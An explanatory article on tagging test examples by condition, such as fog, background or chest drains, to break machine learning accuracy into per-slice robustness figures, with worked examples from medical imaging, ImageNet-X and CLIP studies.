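# Labelling test examples by type of variation to measure robustness under each condition

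## What is a variation tag, and what does an average score hide?

A variation tag is a label that records the conditions in a test example, such as fog, darkness or an unusual background. Researchers use these tags to split a machine learning system's overall test score into a score for each condition, which shows where the system performs well and where it fails. The method works for photographs, driving footage, medical scans and written questions for language models.

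A test set is a collection of examples that developers keep out of training, each with a known right answer called the *task label*, such as "dog" for a photograph or option C for a multiple-choice question. A system's accuracy is the share of examples on which its answer matches the task label. Two examples with the same task label can differ in ways that shouldn't affect the answer, such as whether a dog was photographed during the day or at night. A difference like this is a *variation type*, and each value it can take is a *condition*, so time of day is a variation type and night is a condition. The *tag* records which condition an example shows. All the examples that share a tag, or a combination of tags, form a *slice*.

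For a photograph of a cow on a beach, the task label is "cow", the variation type is background, and the tag is "beach". In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) show the labels that Clarifai, a commercial service, gave to three photographs of cows. For a cow in a pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow by the sea, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore", none of which names an animal. For another seaside picture, the labels included "mammal" but not "cow".

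*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the usual explanation. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a system can do well in training by detecting grass, without learning much about cows. Backgrounds do carry information about the objects in them. In *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), 35 image models had to name the missing object from its background alone, and all of them beat the 0.1% accuracy expected from guessing.

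The same terms apply to text. Suppose a question asks which planet is the largest and offers (A) Mars, (B) Venus, (C) Jupiter and (D) Earth. One version puts each option on its own line, and another puts all four on a single line. The task label is option C in both versions, the variation type is the layout of the options, and the tag is "separate lines" or "single line". A person would barely notice the difference, but the evaluator has to measure whether it changes a language model's answer.

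A tag has to describe the example, not the system's result on it. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* that it is trivial to find a slice with terrible performance by collecting all the examples the system got wrong. That slice has an accuracy of zero and teaches us nothing. A slice of foggy images is useful because someone can define it without looking at the system's answers, and can then collect more foggy images.

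### Two models with the same average

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, of which 900 are clear and 100 are foggy. Two models take the test.

| Model | Clear (900 images) | Foggy (100 images) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 855 right (95%) | 60 right (60%) | 915 right (91.5%) |
| B | 828 right (92%) | 87 right (87%) | 915 right (91.5%) |

Both models make 85 mistakes, so without the fog tags they appear equally good. The tags show that Model A makes 40 of its mistakes, nearly half, on the tenth of the images that contain fog, while Model B makes 13 there.

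The tie also depends on how much of the test set is fog. On a test set that was half fog, model A would score 77.5% and model B 89.5%. With no fog, A would win by 95% to 92%, and someone who only works in clear air could sensibly choose it. An average score describes performance under the test set's particular mix of conditions, and the most common condition affects it most.

Model B is the more robust of the two in the sense used here, because it keeps more of its performance across ordinary variation such as fog. In computer security, "robust" instead describes a system that resists an attacker who deliberately searches for inputs that will break it. A model could cope well with weather and still fail after a carefully chosen change to a few pixels, so evidence about one kind of robustness is poor evidence about the other.

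Robustness to ordinary variation is also separate from accuracy, and both matter. *ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022), a large image test set with hand-made tags, defines a perfectly robust model as one with the same error rate under every tag. A model that is wrong 30% of the time under every tag meets that definition.

The newest systems still show large gaps between slices. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) splits the scores of current leading models by whether the questions are text only or also include other material such as images. The top nine models score between 83% and 97% on the text-only groups of questions, and between 64% and 89% on the mixed ones. The drop is 8 points for GPT-6.2 Astra and more than 46 for Claude Fable 5.1. This comparison is looser than the fog example, because a question with a picture is usually a different question and may be harder.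 Still, someone choosing a model to read diagrams would want to know about a 46-point drop, which a single overall score would hide.

### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

The fog numbers are invented, but Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues found the same pattern in real X-rays (*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, 2020). They use "hidden stratification" to mean that a dataset contains unrecognised subsets on which a model may do much worse than its overall score suggests.

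The disease was pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube through the chest wall that is plainly visible on an X-ray. The images came from CXR-14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. It has task labels for 14 chest diseases but does not record who had a drain. The model was an existing neural network that reproduced a well-known published system.

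The idea for the tag came when a radiologist reviewed X-rays that the model had got wrong, both false alarms and misses, and noticed that the missed cases of collapsed lung (pneumothorax) very often had no chest drain. Oakden-Rayner, who is a radiologist, then tagged each pneumothorax case in the test set as "chest drain" or "no chest drain". The researchers didn't change the model, only how they grouped its results.

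They scored it with the AUC (area under the curve), a common measure in medicine. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen X-ray without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 over the whole test set, close to the published system's, but it was 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without one.

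The model also did better on images with drains by other measures. When it reported a pneumothorax, it was right 90% of the time on images with a drain and 60% of the time on images without one. At a threshold so lenient that it wrongly flagged half of the X-rays without a pneumothorax, it caught 99% of the pneumothorax cases with drains and 85% of those without.

These errors are especially serious because the model did badly on patients whose collapsed lung had not been treated. Their condition can kill them, and they are the ones who might benefit from an automatic warning. Patients with a drain have already been diagnosed and treated. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found drains in 80% of the pneumothorax cases in their test set, so treated patients had most of the influence on the overall score of 0.87, and a regulator who saw only that score would have had no reason to worry.

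The drain itself probably doesn't account for all of the difference between 0.94 and 0.77. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that small untreated pneumothoraces are subtle enough that radiologists often miss them, so the slice without drains may be harder for reasons unrelated to drains.

*Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) partly answers this objection. It compares only the smallest quarter of pneumothoraces, with and without a tube, using eight newer and much larger pretrained models. With a simple classifier on top of the unmodified models, the best one caught 96.7% of the small pneumothoraces that had a tube. On those without a tube, every model did no better than random guessing. Further training helped, but the results stayed modest, and one of the better models reached 72%. Since every case was small, size can't easily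 explain such a big difference.

The 2020 figures belong to one old model and one dataset, and later results vary a good deal:

- Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models that had learned from X-rays paired with written reports. Five did better on images with drains. Their abstract has all six doing so, but the detailed results make an exception of a model called CXR-CLIP.
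- Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, trained a simple classifier on top of one of those six and found only a small difference, with an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.
- Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, found no loss at all in a commercial product. Its AUC for ordinary pneumothorax was 0.981 overall and 0.986 on patients without a drain.

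That last result calls for some caution, because most of the people who wrote the study worked for the company that sells the product (Oakden-Rayner, also a co-author, declared no competing interest), and the test images came from the same population as the training images. But their explanation is plausible. Their system had been trained to detect 124 separate findings, including chest drains. Chest drains were therefore a task label in this study, whereas in the 2020 study they had been only a tag, and a model that has to report drains and collapsed lungs separately should be less likely to confuse them. The largest drop, to 0.968, was for patients who were not upright. Position was the only subgroup the system had not been trained to label, though a collapsed lung is also harder to see in a patient lying down.

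### Three ways to know an example's condition

In the drain study, a person looked at finished images and wrote down what they showed. This is tagging afterwards, and its great advantage is that anyone can do it to an existing test set, even years after the set was made. One radiologist can do the tagging, as in the 2020 study, or several can. Seah and colleagues had three specialists judge every case and combined their opinions with an algorithm that allows for how accurate each specialist tends to be.

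The tagger can also be a model. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) trained a separate drain detector to supply the drain tags it needed on CXR-14. Gannamaneni and colleagues instead use CLIP, a general-purpose model that matches images to text, because few image collections come with tags and paying people to add them is slow and expensive. Either kind of tagger can make mistakes, which put examples in the wrong slice.

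It is simpler to record the condition when the example is made. Beery and colleagues worked with images from camera traps, fixed cameras that photograph passing wildlife, so they knew the location of every picture without having to work it out from the image. They trained a classifier on images from ten locations and tested it on new images from those locations and from nine others in the same region. The error rate was 19% at the familiar locations and 41% at the new ones.

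Hospitals record a lot of information in the same way. For example, Seah and colleagues got most of their position tags from marks that radiographers had already made on the X-rays.

Recorded conditions include only what someone thought to record. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) criticizes the standard medical practice of slicing by whatever the clinical tables contain. Failures that depend on a property of the image signal never show up, because no clinical log records it. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* therefore asks for the information needed to identify each relevant subset to be available, and lists subset results among the important requirements for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration.

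The remaining way is to create the condition. A *perturbation* is a deliberate change to an existing example, so whoever makes the change knows the condition without tagging it. The planet question with its options run together is a perturbation. The images in *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) are also perturbations. They show 33 kinds of object, such as African elephants and dishwashers, against the same list of backgrounds, including water, snow, forest and desert.

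Editing images with software produces combinations that a collection of ordinary pictures would almost never include, such as a dishwasher in the desert. It also allows a *paired comparison*, in which the evaluator checks the system on the same example before and after the change, so a lower score can't be the result of a dishwasher that is harder to recognize. The edited images are less realistic, though. An elephant placed in snow may have odd edges or the wrong light, and a model that fails on it might be reacting to those flaws rather than to the snow.

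## How do tags become a robustness figure for each condition?

*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) describes scoring each slice separately as the standard approach. There are several ways to compare or combine these scores, and the choice can determine which model looks better.

### Measures for one condition

The simplest measure is *accuracy on a slice*:

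accuracy(c) = correct answers in slice c ÷ examples in slice c

In fog, model A from the earlier example is right 60 times out of 100, or 60%, and model B is right 87% of the time. The other measures all start from this accuracy.

The *gap* is how much accuracy a condition costs compared with some reference:

gap(c) = accuracy(reference) − accuracy(c)

Measured against the whole test set, the fog gap is 91.5 − 60 = 31.5 points for model A and 4.5 for model B. Measured against clear images, the gaps are 35 and 5. The gap from the overall score depends on how much fog the test set contains, because foggy images also lower the overall score. If half the test set were foggy, model A's gap from the overall score would shrink to 17.5 points, while its gap from clear images would still be 35. A baseline condition, such as clear images, is therefore usually the better reference, and a report has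 to name the one it uses.

A small gap can also come from a model that had little accuracy to lose. In *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022) measured how far image models' accuracy fell when an object left its usual pose, size or background. In one set of tests, with a simple classifier on top of each unmodified model, MAE had the smallest average gap (7.2 points) but was right only 21% of the time on objects in their usual setting. CLIP was right 72% of the time and had an average gap of 19.2 points. With unusual poses, CLIP lost 42 points and MAE lost 14, but CLIP was still more accurate, at about 30% compared with about 7% for MAE.

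The *error ratio* compares mistakes instead of correct answers:

error ratio(c) = error rate in slice c ÷ error rate on the whole test set

Model A's ratio in fog is 0.40/0.085 = 4.7 and model B's is 0.13/0.085 = 1.5. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues show that dividing a condition's share of the mistakes by its share of the images gives the same number. Fog accounts for 47% of model A's mistakes (40 of 85) but 10% of the images, and 47/10 is 4.7. The ratio therefore measures how concentrated the mistakes are in one condition.

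The ratio of a condition's share of the mistakes to its share of the test set has a maximum that depends on how common the condition is, which makes common and rare conditions hard to compare. If fog covers 10% of the test set, its ratio can't exceed 10, because fog can't account for more than 100% of the mistakes. For a condition that covers half the test set, the maximum is 2.

### Combining the conditions into one number

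*Worst-condition accuracy* is the lowest slice accuracy, which is 60% for model A and 87% for model B. It is useful when you don't know what mix of conditions the system will encounter, because accuracy on any mix is a weighted average of the slice accuracies and so can't be lower than the lowest one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use this equivalence to define their goal in *Change is Hard*: doing well under the worst possible mix is the same as doing well on the worst group. This lower bound holds only for the listed conditions, and only if, for example, the fog in use resembles the fog in the test.

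*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets with realistic variation, includes the task of identifying land use from satellite images. One model was right on 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa, and the paper reports the lower figure as the model's score.

The worst score depends heavily on how finely the data is divided, so two worst-condition scores are comparable only if they come from the same list of slices. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) points out that the expected minimum falls as the number of groups grows, since each extra group is another chance to find a hard one, and suggests a measure based on the few worst groups instead. On satellite images from the same collection that Koh and colleagues used, *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) found a much worse result when the data was divided by task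 label as well as by year and region.

The name of a robustness figure can mislead, because a score called "worst" may be an average. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) takes the lowest of four group accuracies for each attribute, then averages those minimums over the attributes. A model with minimums of 40% on one attribute and 90% on another therefore gets a "worst" score of 65%.

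The *equal-weight average* gives every condition the same say:

equal-weight average = sum of the slice accuracies ÷ number of slices

Model A gets (95 + 60)/2 = 77.5% and model B gets 89.5%. Weighting the conditions equally stops the most common one from dominating the score, but the weights depend on how someone divided up the conditions. If a colleague splits fog into "light fog" and "dense fog", fog gets two thirds of the weight, and model A drops to 71.7% even if its accuracy is 60% in both.

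When the conditions of use are known, it makes more sense to weight by those:

reweighted average = sum of (expected share of condition c × accuracy(c))

At a harbour where 30% of images are foggy, model A should score 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 60 = 84.5%, and model B 90.5%.

*Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) borrows this correction from epidemiology and polling, where pollsters use it when their sample contains too many pensioners. Users write short rules that tag examples automatically, such as one that finds negated sentences by looking for the word "not". The rules run on unlabelled data from the new setting, so nobody has to work out the correct answers there. In the paper's tests, the estimates were up to three times as accurate as those from standard methods that weight by the raw inputs.

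Reweighting can't help with a condition that is missing from the test set, because there is no accuracy to multiply. It also fails if conditions change in a way the tags don't capture. If the harbour's fog is much denser than the fog in the test images, the 60% no longer applies.

An "average accuracy" in a published table could use any of these weights, or others. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), for instance, weights each group's accuracy by the group's size in the training data.

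### The same examples, before and after

A paired comparison allows a more direct measure:

average drop = (correct answers before the change − correct answers after it) ÷ number of pairs

The fog test set has no pairs, so suppose someone adds artificial fog to its 900 clear images. Model A falls from 855 correct answers to 585, a drop of 30 percentage points, and model B falls from 828 to 783, a drop of 5. Model A's drop is smaller than its 35-point gap between real clear and real foggy images. Either the artificial fog is milder than the real fog, or the real foggy images are also harder for some other reason.

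Pairs also reveal changes that cancel out. Model A's net loss of 270 could consist of 280 answers that went from right to wrong and 10 that went the other way.

Some studies report the largest drop instead of the average. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made harmless changes to the prompts in six multiple-choice tests, grouped the changes by type, and reported the largest drop in each group. For changes to individual words, such as typos, the largest drop averaged 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5 run with minimal reasoning. They also reported the range between the best and worst results in each group. When Claude's prompts had stray characters at the beginning or end, the largest drop was 1.9 points but the range was 3.3, so some of these changes must have raised its score.

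### A ratio can rise when nothing gets worse

If engineers halve model A's error rate on clear images, from 5% to 2.5%, without changing its 40% error rate in fog, its overall error rate falls from 8.5% to 6.25%. Its error ratio in fog then rises to 0.40/0.0625 = 6.4.

| Measure | Model A | Model A, improved | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 91.5% | 93.75% | 91.5% |
| Accuracy in fog (the worst condition) | 60% | 60% | 87% |
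| Gap from the whole test set | 31.5 points | 33.75 points | 4.5 points |
| Gap from clear images | 35 points | 37.5 points | 5 points |
| Error ratio in fog | 4.7 | 6.4 | 1.5 |
| Equal-weight average | 77.5% | 78.75% | 89.5% |
| Average with 30% fog | 84.5% | 86.25% | 90.5% |

The improved model is at least as good as the old one in every condition, yet both gaps and the ratio got worse. These measures are accurate as descriptions, since a larger share of the remaining mistakes now occurs in fog, but they are bad targets.

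Making a model worse can also narrow a gap. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found that real training methods do this. They trained classifiers on photographs of celebrities, with a penalty for performing differently on men and women. Stronger penalties reduced the difference, but accuracy fell for every group, including the already worst-off one. They recommend reporting the accuracy of the worst group, which falls when every group does worse.

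### Better models tend to be better in every condition

A model's overall accuracy limits how low its accuracy on a slice of the test set can be. As Youbi Idrissi and colleagues note, a model with 100% accuracy overall must have 100% on every slice. If fog images make up a tenth of the test set, 91.5% overall accuracy allows fog accuracy as low as 15%, but 99% guarantees at least 90%.

Overall accuracy also predicts performance on separate images. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested 790 models on small photographs and on the same photographs with artificial fog. A straight line on rescaled axes accounted for 99% of the variation in fog accuracy.

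Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, offer the explanation that a better model usually gets right nearly everything a weaker one does, plus some more. In every pair of the 66 image models they compared, the weaker model was right and the stronger one wrong on fewer than 9% of images. They prove that if this pattern holds and the new images aren't too different from the old, the models' accuracies must lie close to a line.

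This creates a problem for anyone who wants to measure robustness in particular. A new training method may raise accuracy in fog only because it raises accuracy everywhere. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore proposed *effective robustness*, the accuracy in the new condition beyond what a model's standard accuracy predicts:

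effective robustness = accuracy in the new condition − predicted accuracy

The prediction comes from a line fitted to the accuracies of many ordinary models, 78 in their study. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) describes the usual procedure, which first converts each accuracy x to ln(x) − ln(1 − x). This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a straight line through raw percentages would eventually predict scores below 0% or above 100%.

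Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the new images, but it started much higher. If the line predicted 68% for the first and 80% for the second (invented figures), their effective robustness would be +7 and −4 points. The fog models are simpler to compare. They have the same overall accuracy, so any line would predict the same fog accuracy for both, and model B's effective robustness would be 27 points higher.

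Effective robustness shares the weakness of the error ratio. The improved model A has a higher overall accuracy, which raises its predicted accuracy in fog, but it still scores 60% there, so its effective robustness falls. For this reason Taori and colleagues pair the measure with *relative robustness*, the change in accuracy in the new condition after an intervention, and want both to be positive, which they often are not. Models trained to resist attackers had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one test of neighbouring video frames, but for a common type of network that training lowered accuracy on the difficult frames by an average of 8.5 points.

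The linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy under a new condition does not always hold. Miller and colleagues found a much weaker relationship for random pixel noise, and in a test on tumour tissue, models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals scored from about 50% to 95% at a new one.

Models with higher standard accuracy can do better on new examples overall but worse on some subsets of them. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found such subsets, which sometimes contained more than half of the new examples. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes a chest X-ray case in which some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. An algorithm searched for these subsets,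 so they show that such reversals exist, but not how often an ordinary tag like "fog" would reveal one.

### Equal error rates are not always the right target

Fog can hide an object completely, and then no system that relies on the photograph can identify it except by luck. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, formalise this by splitting a group's error into three parts. *Noise* is the error that even the best possible system would make with the same input. *Bias* comes from using a type of model that can't represent the right rule, and *variance* comes from which examples happen to be in a limited training set. They prove that if two groups have different amounts of noise, the only ways to equalise their error rates are to collect more information or to accept a model worse than the best possible one. For fog, this means adding radar or accepting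 more errors on photographs taken in clear air.

Suppose the best possible system would be wrong on 10% of the foggy images and 1% of the clear ones. Then model B's 13% error rate in fog includes only 3 percentage points of avoidable error, while its 8% on clear images includes 7. Engineers who relied on its error ratio of 1.5 would work on fog, even though they could gain more on clear images. Model A has 30 points of avoidable error in fog, so its engineers should start there.

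Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, reach a similar conclusion about groups of patients. Even the best possible model generally performs differently across groups whose health differs, so unequal scores alone don't prove a model is defective.

Nobody knows the 10% and the 1%, because noise is hard to estimate for something as complicated as a photograph. But noise is the same for every model given the same input, so it cancels when Chen, Johansson and Sontag compare two models. The 27-point difference between models A and B in fog is therefore easier to interpret than the 35-point difference between fog and clear air for model A.

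In some tests, we can reasonably expect a model to score as well on altered questions as on the originals. Romanou and colleagues had a language model and human annotators check their altered questions, and 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information. Missing information therefore can't explain a model's failures on those cases.

### Which figures belong together

A report should give the accuracy and the number of examples for every slice, since a score from 20 images needs a far wider confidence interval than one from 2,000. It should also give the overall accuracy, the test set's mix of conditions, and the name and score of the worst condition. If the evaluator knows where the system will work, the report should include the reweighted average and its weights. Every gap should be reported with the reference it is measured against, and every error ratio with the two error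 rates used to compute it. If there are enough comparable models to fit a line, effective robustness is worth adding, along with the raw accuracy in the condition.

The report should also state its purpose. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) distinguishes evaluations meant to show whether a difference exists from those meant to find its cause, and all the measures above are of the first kind. A fair summary for model A would be 91.5% overall on a test set with 10% fog, 95% on 900 clear images, 60% on 100 foggy ones, and an expected 84.5% at a harbour with 30% fog.

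## What was learned by tagging a whole image test set by hand?

The fog example assumed that someone had already tagged every image. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues had people do this for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers have long used to compare image models. Their ImageNet-X tags cover all 50,000 validation images, which most researchers use as a test set, and 12,000 random training images. The models they scored in 2022 are now outdated, but later researchers have reused both the tags and the method.

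### Three typical images and sixteen boxes

Without other images for comparison, people can't easily tell how a photograph varies, such as whether a teapot is unusually large in the frame. The annotators therefore saw each image beside three typical images of its class and ticked any of sixteen factors that set it apart. They also described the difference in a sentence or phrase and summed it up in a word or two.

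The sample form in the paper shows another cow by the sea. The annotator ticked six boxes (pose, partial view, object blocking, smaller, background and colour), described the picture as "cow in water at the beach" and summed up the difference as "beach, far-away".

The typical images for each class were the three that ResNet-50, a widely used neural network from 2015, classified correctly with the most confidence. This could have produced references that suit only ResNet-50, but 115 more accurate models averaged 99.4% accuracy on them, so they seem to be easy for any good model.

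Because of the comparison, every tag is relative, so "darker" means darker than the class's typical images. If the typical jellyfish floats in black water, another jellyfish in black water isn't tagged "darker", while a slightly dim teapot might be. An engineer therefore can't use results on the "darker" images to tell how well a model performs at night.

| Factor | How the image differs from the typical ones | Images ticked | Images with this top factor |
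|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | Different pose or position in the frame | 39,862 | 15,031 |
| Background | Different background | 35,467 | 14,743 |
| Pattern | Different pattern, such as stripes | 15,401 | 5,938 |
| Colour | Different colour | 12,995 | 6,138 |
| Subcategory | Distinct type or breed within the class | 3,606 | 586 |
| Smaller | Object fills little of the image | 2,866 | 1,449 |
| Shape | Different shape | 1,889 | 675 |
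| Multiple objects | Another prominent object is present | 1,837 | 41 |
| Partial view | The frame cuts off part of the object | 1,504 | 640 |
| Texture | Different texture, such as a shorn sheep | 878 | 283 |
| Style | Different image style, such as a sketch | 574 | 44 |
| Darker | Darker lighting | 515 | 123 |
| Larger | Object dominates the image | 390 | 151 |
| Object blocking | Another object partly covers it | 219 | 80 |
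| Person blocking | A person or body part partly covers it | 105 | 60 |
| Brighter | Brighter lighting | 95 | 45 |

### From several ticks to one

Annotators ticked pose for 80% of the validation images and background for 71%, unsurprisingly, since two photographs rarely share either. We can't learn much from a slice that contains 80% of the test set, because its error ratio can't exceed 1.25.

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues therefore kept one *top factor* per image for their main analysis. They used a language model to turn the annotator's description and the name of each ticked factor into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picked the factor whose list was closest to the description's. The resulting counts, in the last column of the table, add up to 46,027, so about 4,000 images are missing.

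This step changed some slices far more than others. Person blocking stayed the top factor for 57% of the images ticked for it, but multiple objects did so for only 2%. A likely reason is that an annotator who sees a dog beside a bicycle writes "bicycle", which isn't close in meaning to "multiple objects". The 41 images left in that slice are an unusual subset of the original 1,837.

The pose slice contains images whose *main* difference is pose, and many of them may differ in little else. Nearly 25,000 images with a pose tick fall outside the slice, so the comparison is not between unusual poses and ordinary ones.

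### Similar weaknesses in very different models

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues studied 2,200 models and, for 209 of them, plotted accuracy under each factor against overall accuracy. The models differed in design, training data and training method, yet those with similar overall accuracy had very similar accuracy under each factor. Most did comparatively poorly on subcategory, texture, object blocking, multiple objects and shape, and comparatively well on pose, pattern, background and colour. Models with more training data were more accurate across the factors, while training methods designed to improve robustness made no significant difference.

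The worked example is a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. It was right on 84% of all images, but its error ratio was between 2.02 and 2.11 for texture, object blocking and subcategory. This means it got about a third of the images in each of those groups wrong, compared with 16% overall. ResNet-50 had a higher ratio for texture, about 2.5.

Agreement between many models is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the models were tested on the same images. If some of the 80 images in the object-blocking slice happen to be hard for a reason other than blocking, nearly every model will fail on them, and testing a thousand more models won't show that blocking wasn't the cause.

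Some of the finer comparisons depend on a few photographs. Multiple objects was the top factor in 41 images. On these, ResNet-50 had an error ratio of 2.03 and SimCLR, a similar network that learned without task labels, had 1.22. If both models were wrong on a quarter of all images, that difference would amount to eight of the 41. The paper also splits the results by 17 broad groups of classes, and associates the transformer's mistakes on dogs with multiple objects and differences between breeds, but the average group has fewer than three images whose top factor is multiple objects.

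Models make fewer mistakes when pose is the main difference than they do on the average ImageNet photograph, which is usually tagged for pose as well. This doesn't mean that pose is harmless, since CLIP did much worse on unusual poses in Ibrahim and colleagues' tests.

Accuracy on the slices tracks overall accuracy closely, partly because the slices are parts of the test set used to compute the overall score. *PUG* (2023), which tests models on photorealistic computer-generated images with known factors of variation, reports no statistically significant relationship between ImageNet accuracy and robustness to those factors. One model in that study did better than another on ImageNet photographs but worse on the generated images under every factor.

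### Did colour training really hurt pose?

The tags can also show what a training method changes. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues trained ResNet-50 many times with the same settings and varied only the random seed and the strength of one *data augmentation*, a random alteration of the training images. They tried three:

- Random cropping lowered the error ratios for pose and partial view, as they expected, and also for pattern. It raised the ratio for subcategory.
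- Blurring lowered the ratio for texture, perhaps because blur removes fine texture and forces the network to use something else. It raised the ratio for pose.
- Colour jitter, which randomly changes brightness, contrast and colour, lowered the ratios for colour and darker images. It raised the ratio for pose.

The abstract describes the last result as colour jitter "surprisingly" hurting robustness to pose. In Youbi Idrissi and colleagues' plot, the ratio rose only slightly, from roughly 0.78 to 0.82. The ratio can also rise when nothing gets worse, as model A's did in fog. Here, a fall in the overall error rate from 25% to 23.8%, with no new mistakes on pose, would be enough to cause the rise.

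So colour jitter shifted the mistakes towards the pose slice, but we can't tell from the ratio alone whether it caused more mistakes there. We would need the raw error rate for each slice. Either way, an augmentation aimed at one factor can change the balance among others.

### One annotator per image

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues trained their annotators and had several people review a subset of the images, but only one person tagged each image in the final set, so users of the tags can't calculate how often two annotators would agree.

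The training images provide an indirect check. The paper describes their tags as similar to those of the validation images, which seems fair for most factors, but annotators ticked pattern for 57% of the training images and only 31% of the validation images. The photographs themselves may differ, and the form for the training images had two boxes for pose instead of one, but a near doubling suggests that the annotators' idea of a noteworthy pattern changed between the two rounds. Whether a teapot's floral border counts as a different pattern is a matter of judgement, so the images included in a slice based on such tags depend on who did the tagging.

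### The same tags on CLIP models

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues released the tags with a small software package, so scoring a new model on them takes little work. Two later studies used the tags to compare ordinary image classifiers with CLIP models.

Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, found that texture had the highest error ratio for all four of their main models. The summary ratios across factors were 1.43 to 1.50 for classifiers trained on ImageNet labels and 1.19 to 1.33 for CLIP models. They concluded that CLIP models make fewer mistakes relative to their accuracy.

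A model can have a better ratio and still make more errors. The medium-sized transformer with ordinary training was right on 85.5% of ImageNet images, and its CLIP counterpart on 67.0%. Multiplying each model's ratio by its overall error rate gives an average error per slice of about 21% for the ordinary model and 39% for CLIP. The ordinary model is therefore the better of the two for ImageNet-like photographs, despite its worse ratio. The ratio also rose among the CLIP transformers as their accuracy improved, from 1.19 for the medium-sized one to 1.31 for the largest, which was right on 77.3% of images.

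Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, measured effective robustness, which adjusts for a model's overall accuracy. They tested 84 CLIP models without further training, 44 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, and 127 other models. The CLIP models did better than expected on images tagged subcategory, smaller, colour, shape, texture and larger. They did worse on pose and partial view, and about the same as other models on background.

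Robustness also depended on the training data. CLIP models trained on the LAION dataset were more robust to variation in shape, while those trained on WIT were more robust to variation in background and pose. This is more useful than a general ranking because it gives someone who expects a particular kind of variation a reason to choose one training set over another.

Tu and colleagues used only the ten factors that they thought had enough images. These are the ten with the highest top-factor counts, and the least common of them, "larger", has 151 images. Object blocking, one of the main weaknesses in the 2022 results, was not included.

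### The same sixteen factors in people's homes

*Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (Gustafson, Richards and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from families with different incomes around the world. The team, which shared several members with the ImageNet-X project, wanted to know why models do worse on pictures from poorer homes. CLIP's accuracy, for example, was 25.7% lower for low-income households than for high-income ones.

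Ten annotators tagged about 14,000 images by comparing each with three typical images of its class, and ticked 3.2 factors per image on average. Most factors were about equally common at every income level. The exception was texture, which they ticked on 10.2% of low-income images, 4.2% of middle-income images and 2.0% of high-income images. Texture was also 1.88 times as common among CLIP's mistakes as among all the images, the highest ratio for any factor.

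The reference images may exaggerate the difference between incomes. Most were again selected using ResNet-50's confidence, and models of this kind do better on pictures from richer homes. If most of the "typical" sofas came from such homes, sofas from poorer homes would look different by definition. The tags would still record how an object differs from those the model classifies confidently, but 10.2% would be a poor estimate of how often sofas and roofs in poor households have an unusual texture in any broader sense.

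Gustafson and colleagues then applied the finding by comparing an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained to rely less on texture. They counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the model's top five predictions. Accuracy over all images rose only from 32.2% to 33.0%, but on low-income images with a texture tag it rose from 25.2% to 29.3%. For texture-tagged images from Asia, the gain was only 0.6 percentage points. Accuracy remained low everywhere, so the change does not solve the problem, but it shows how researchers can use a tag to choose a change and then test it.

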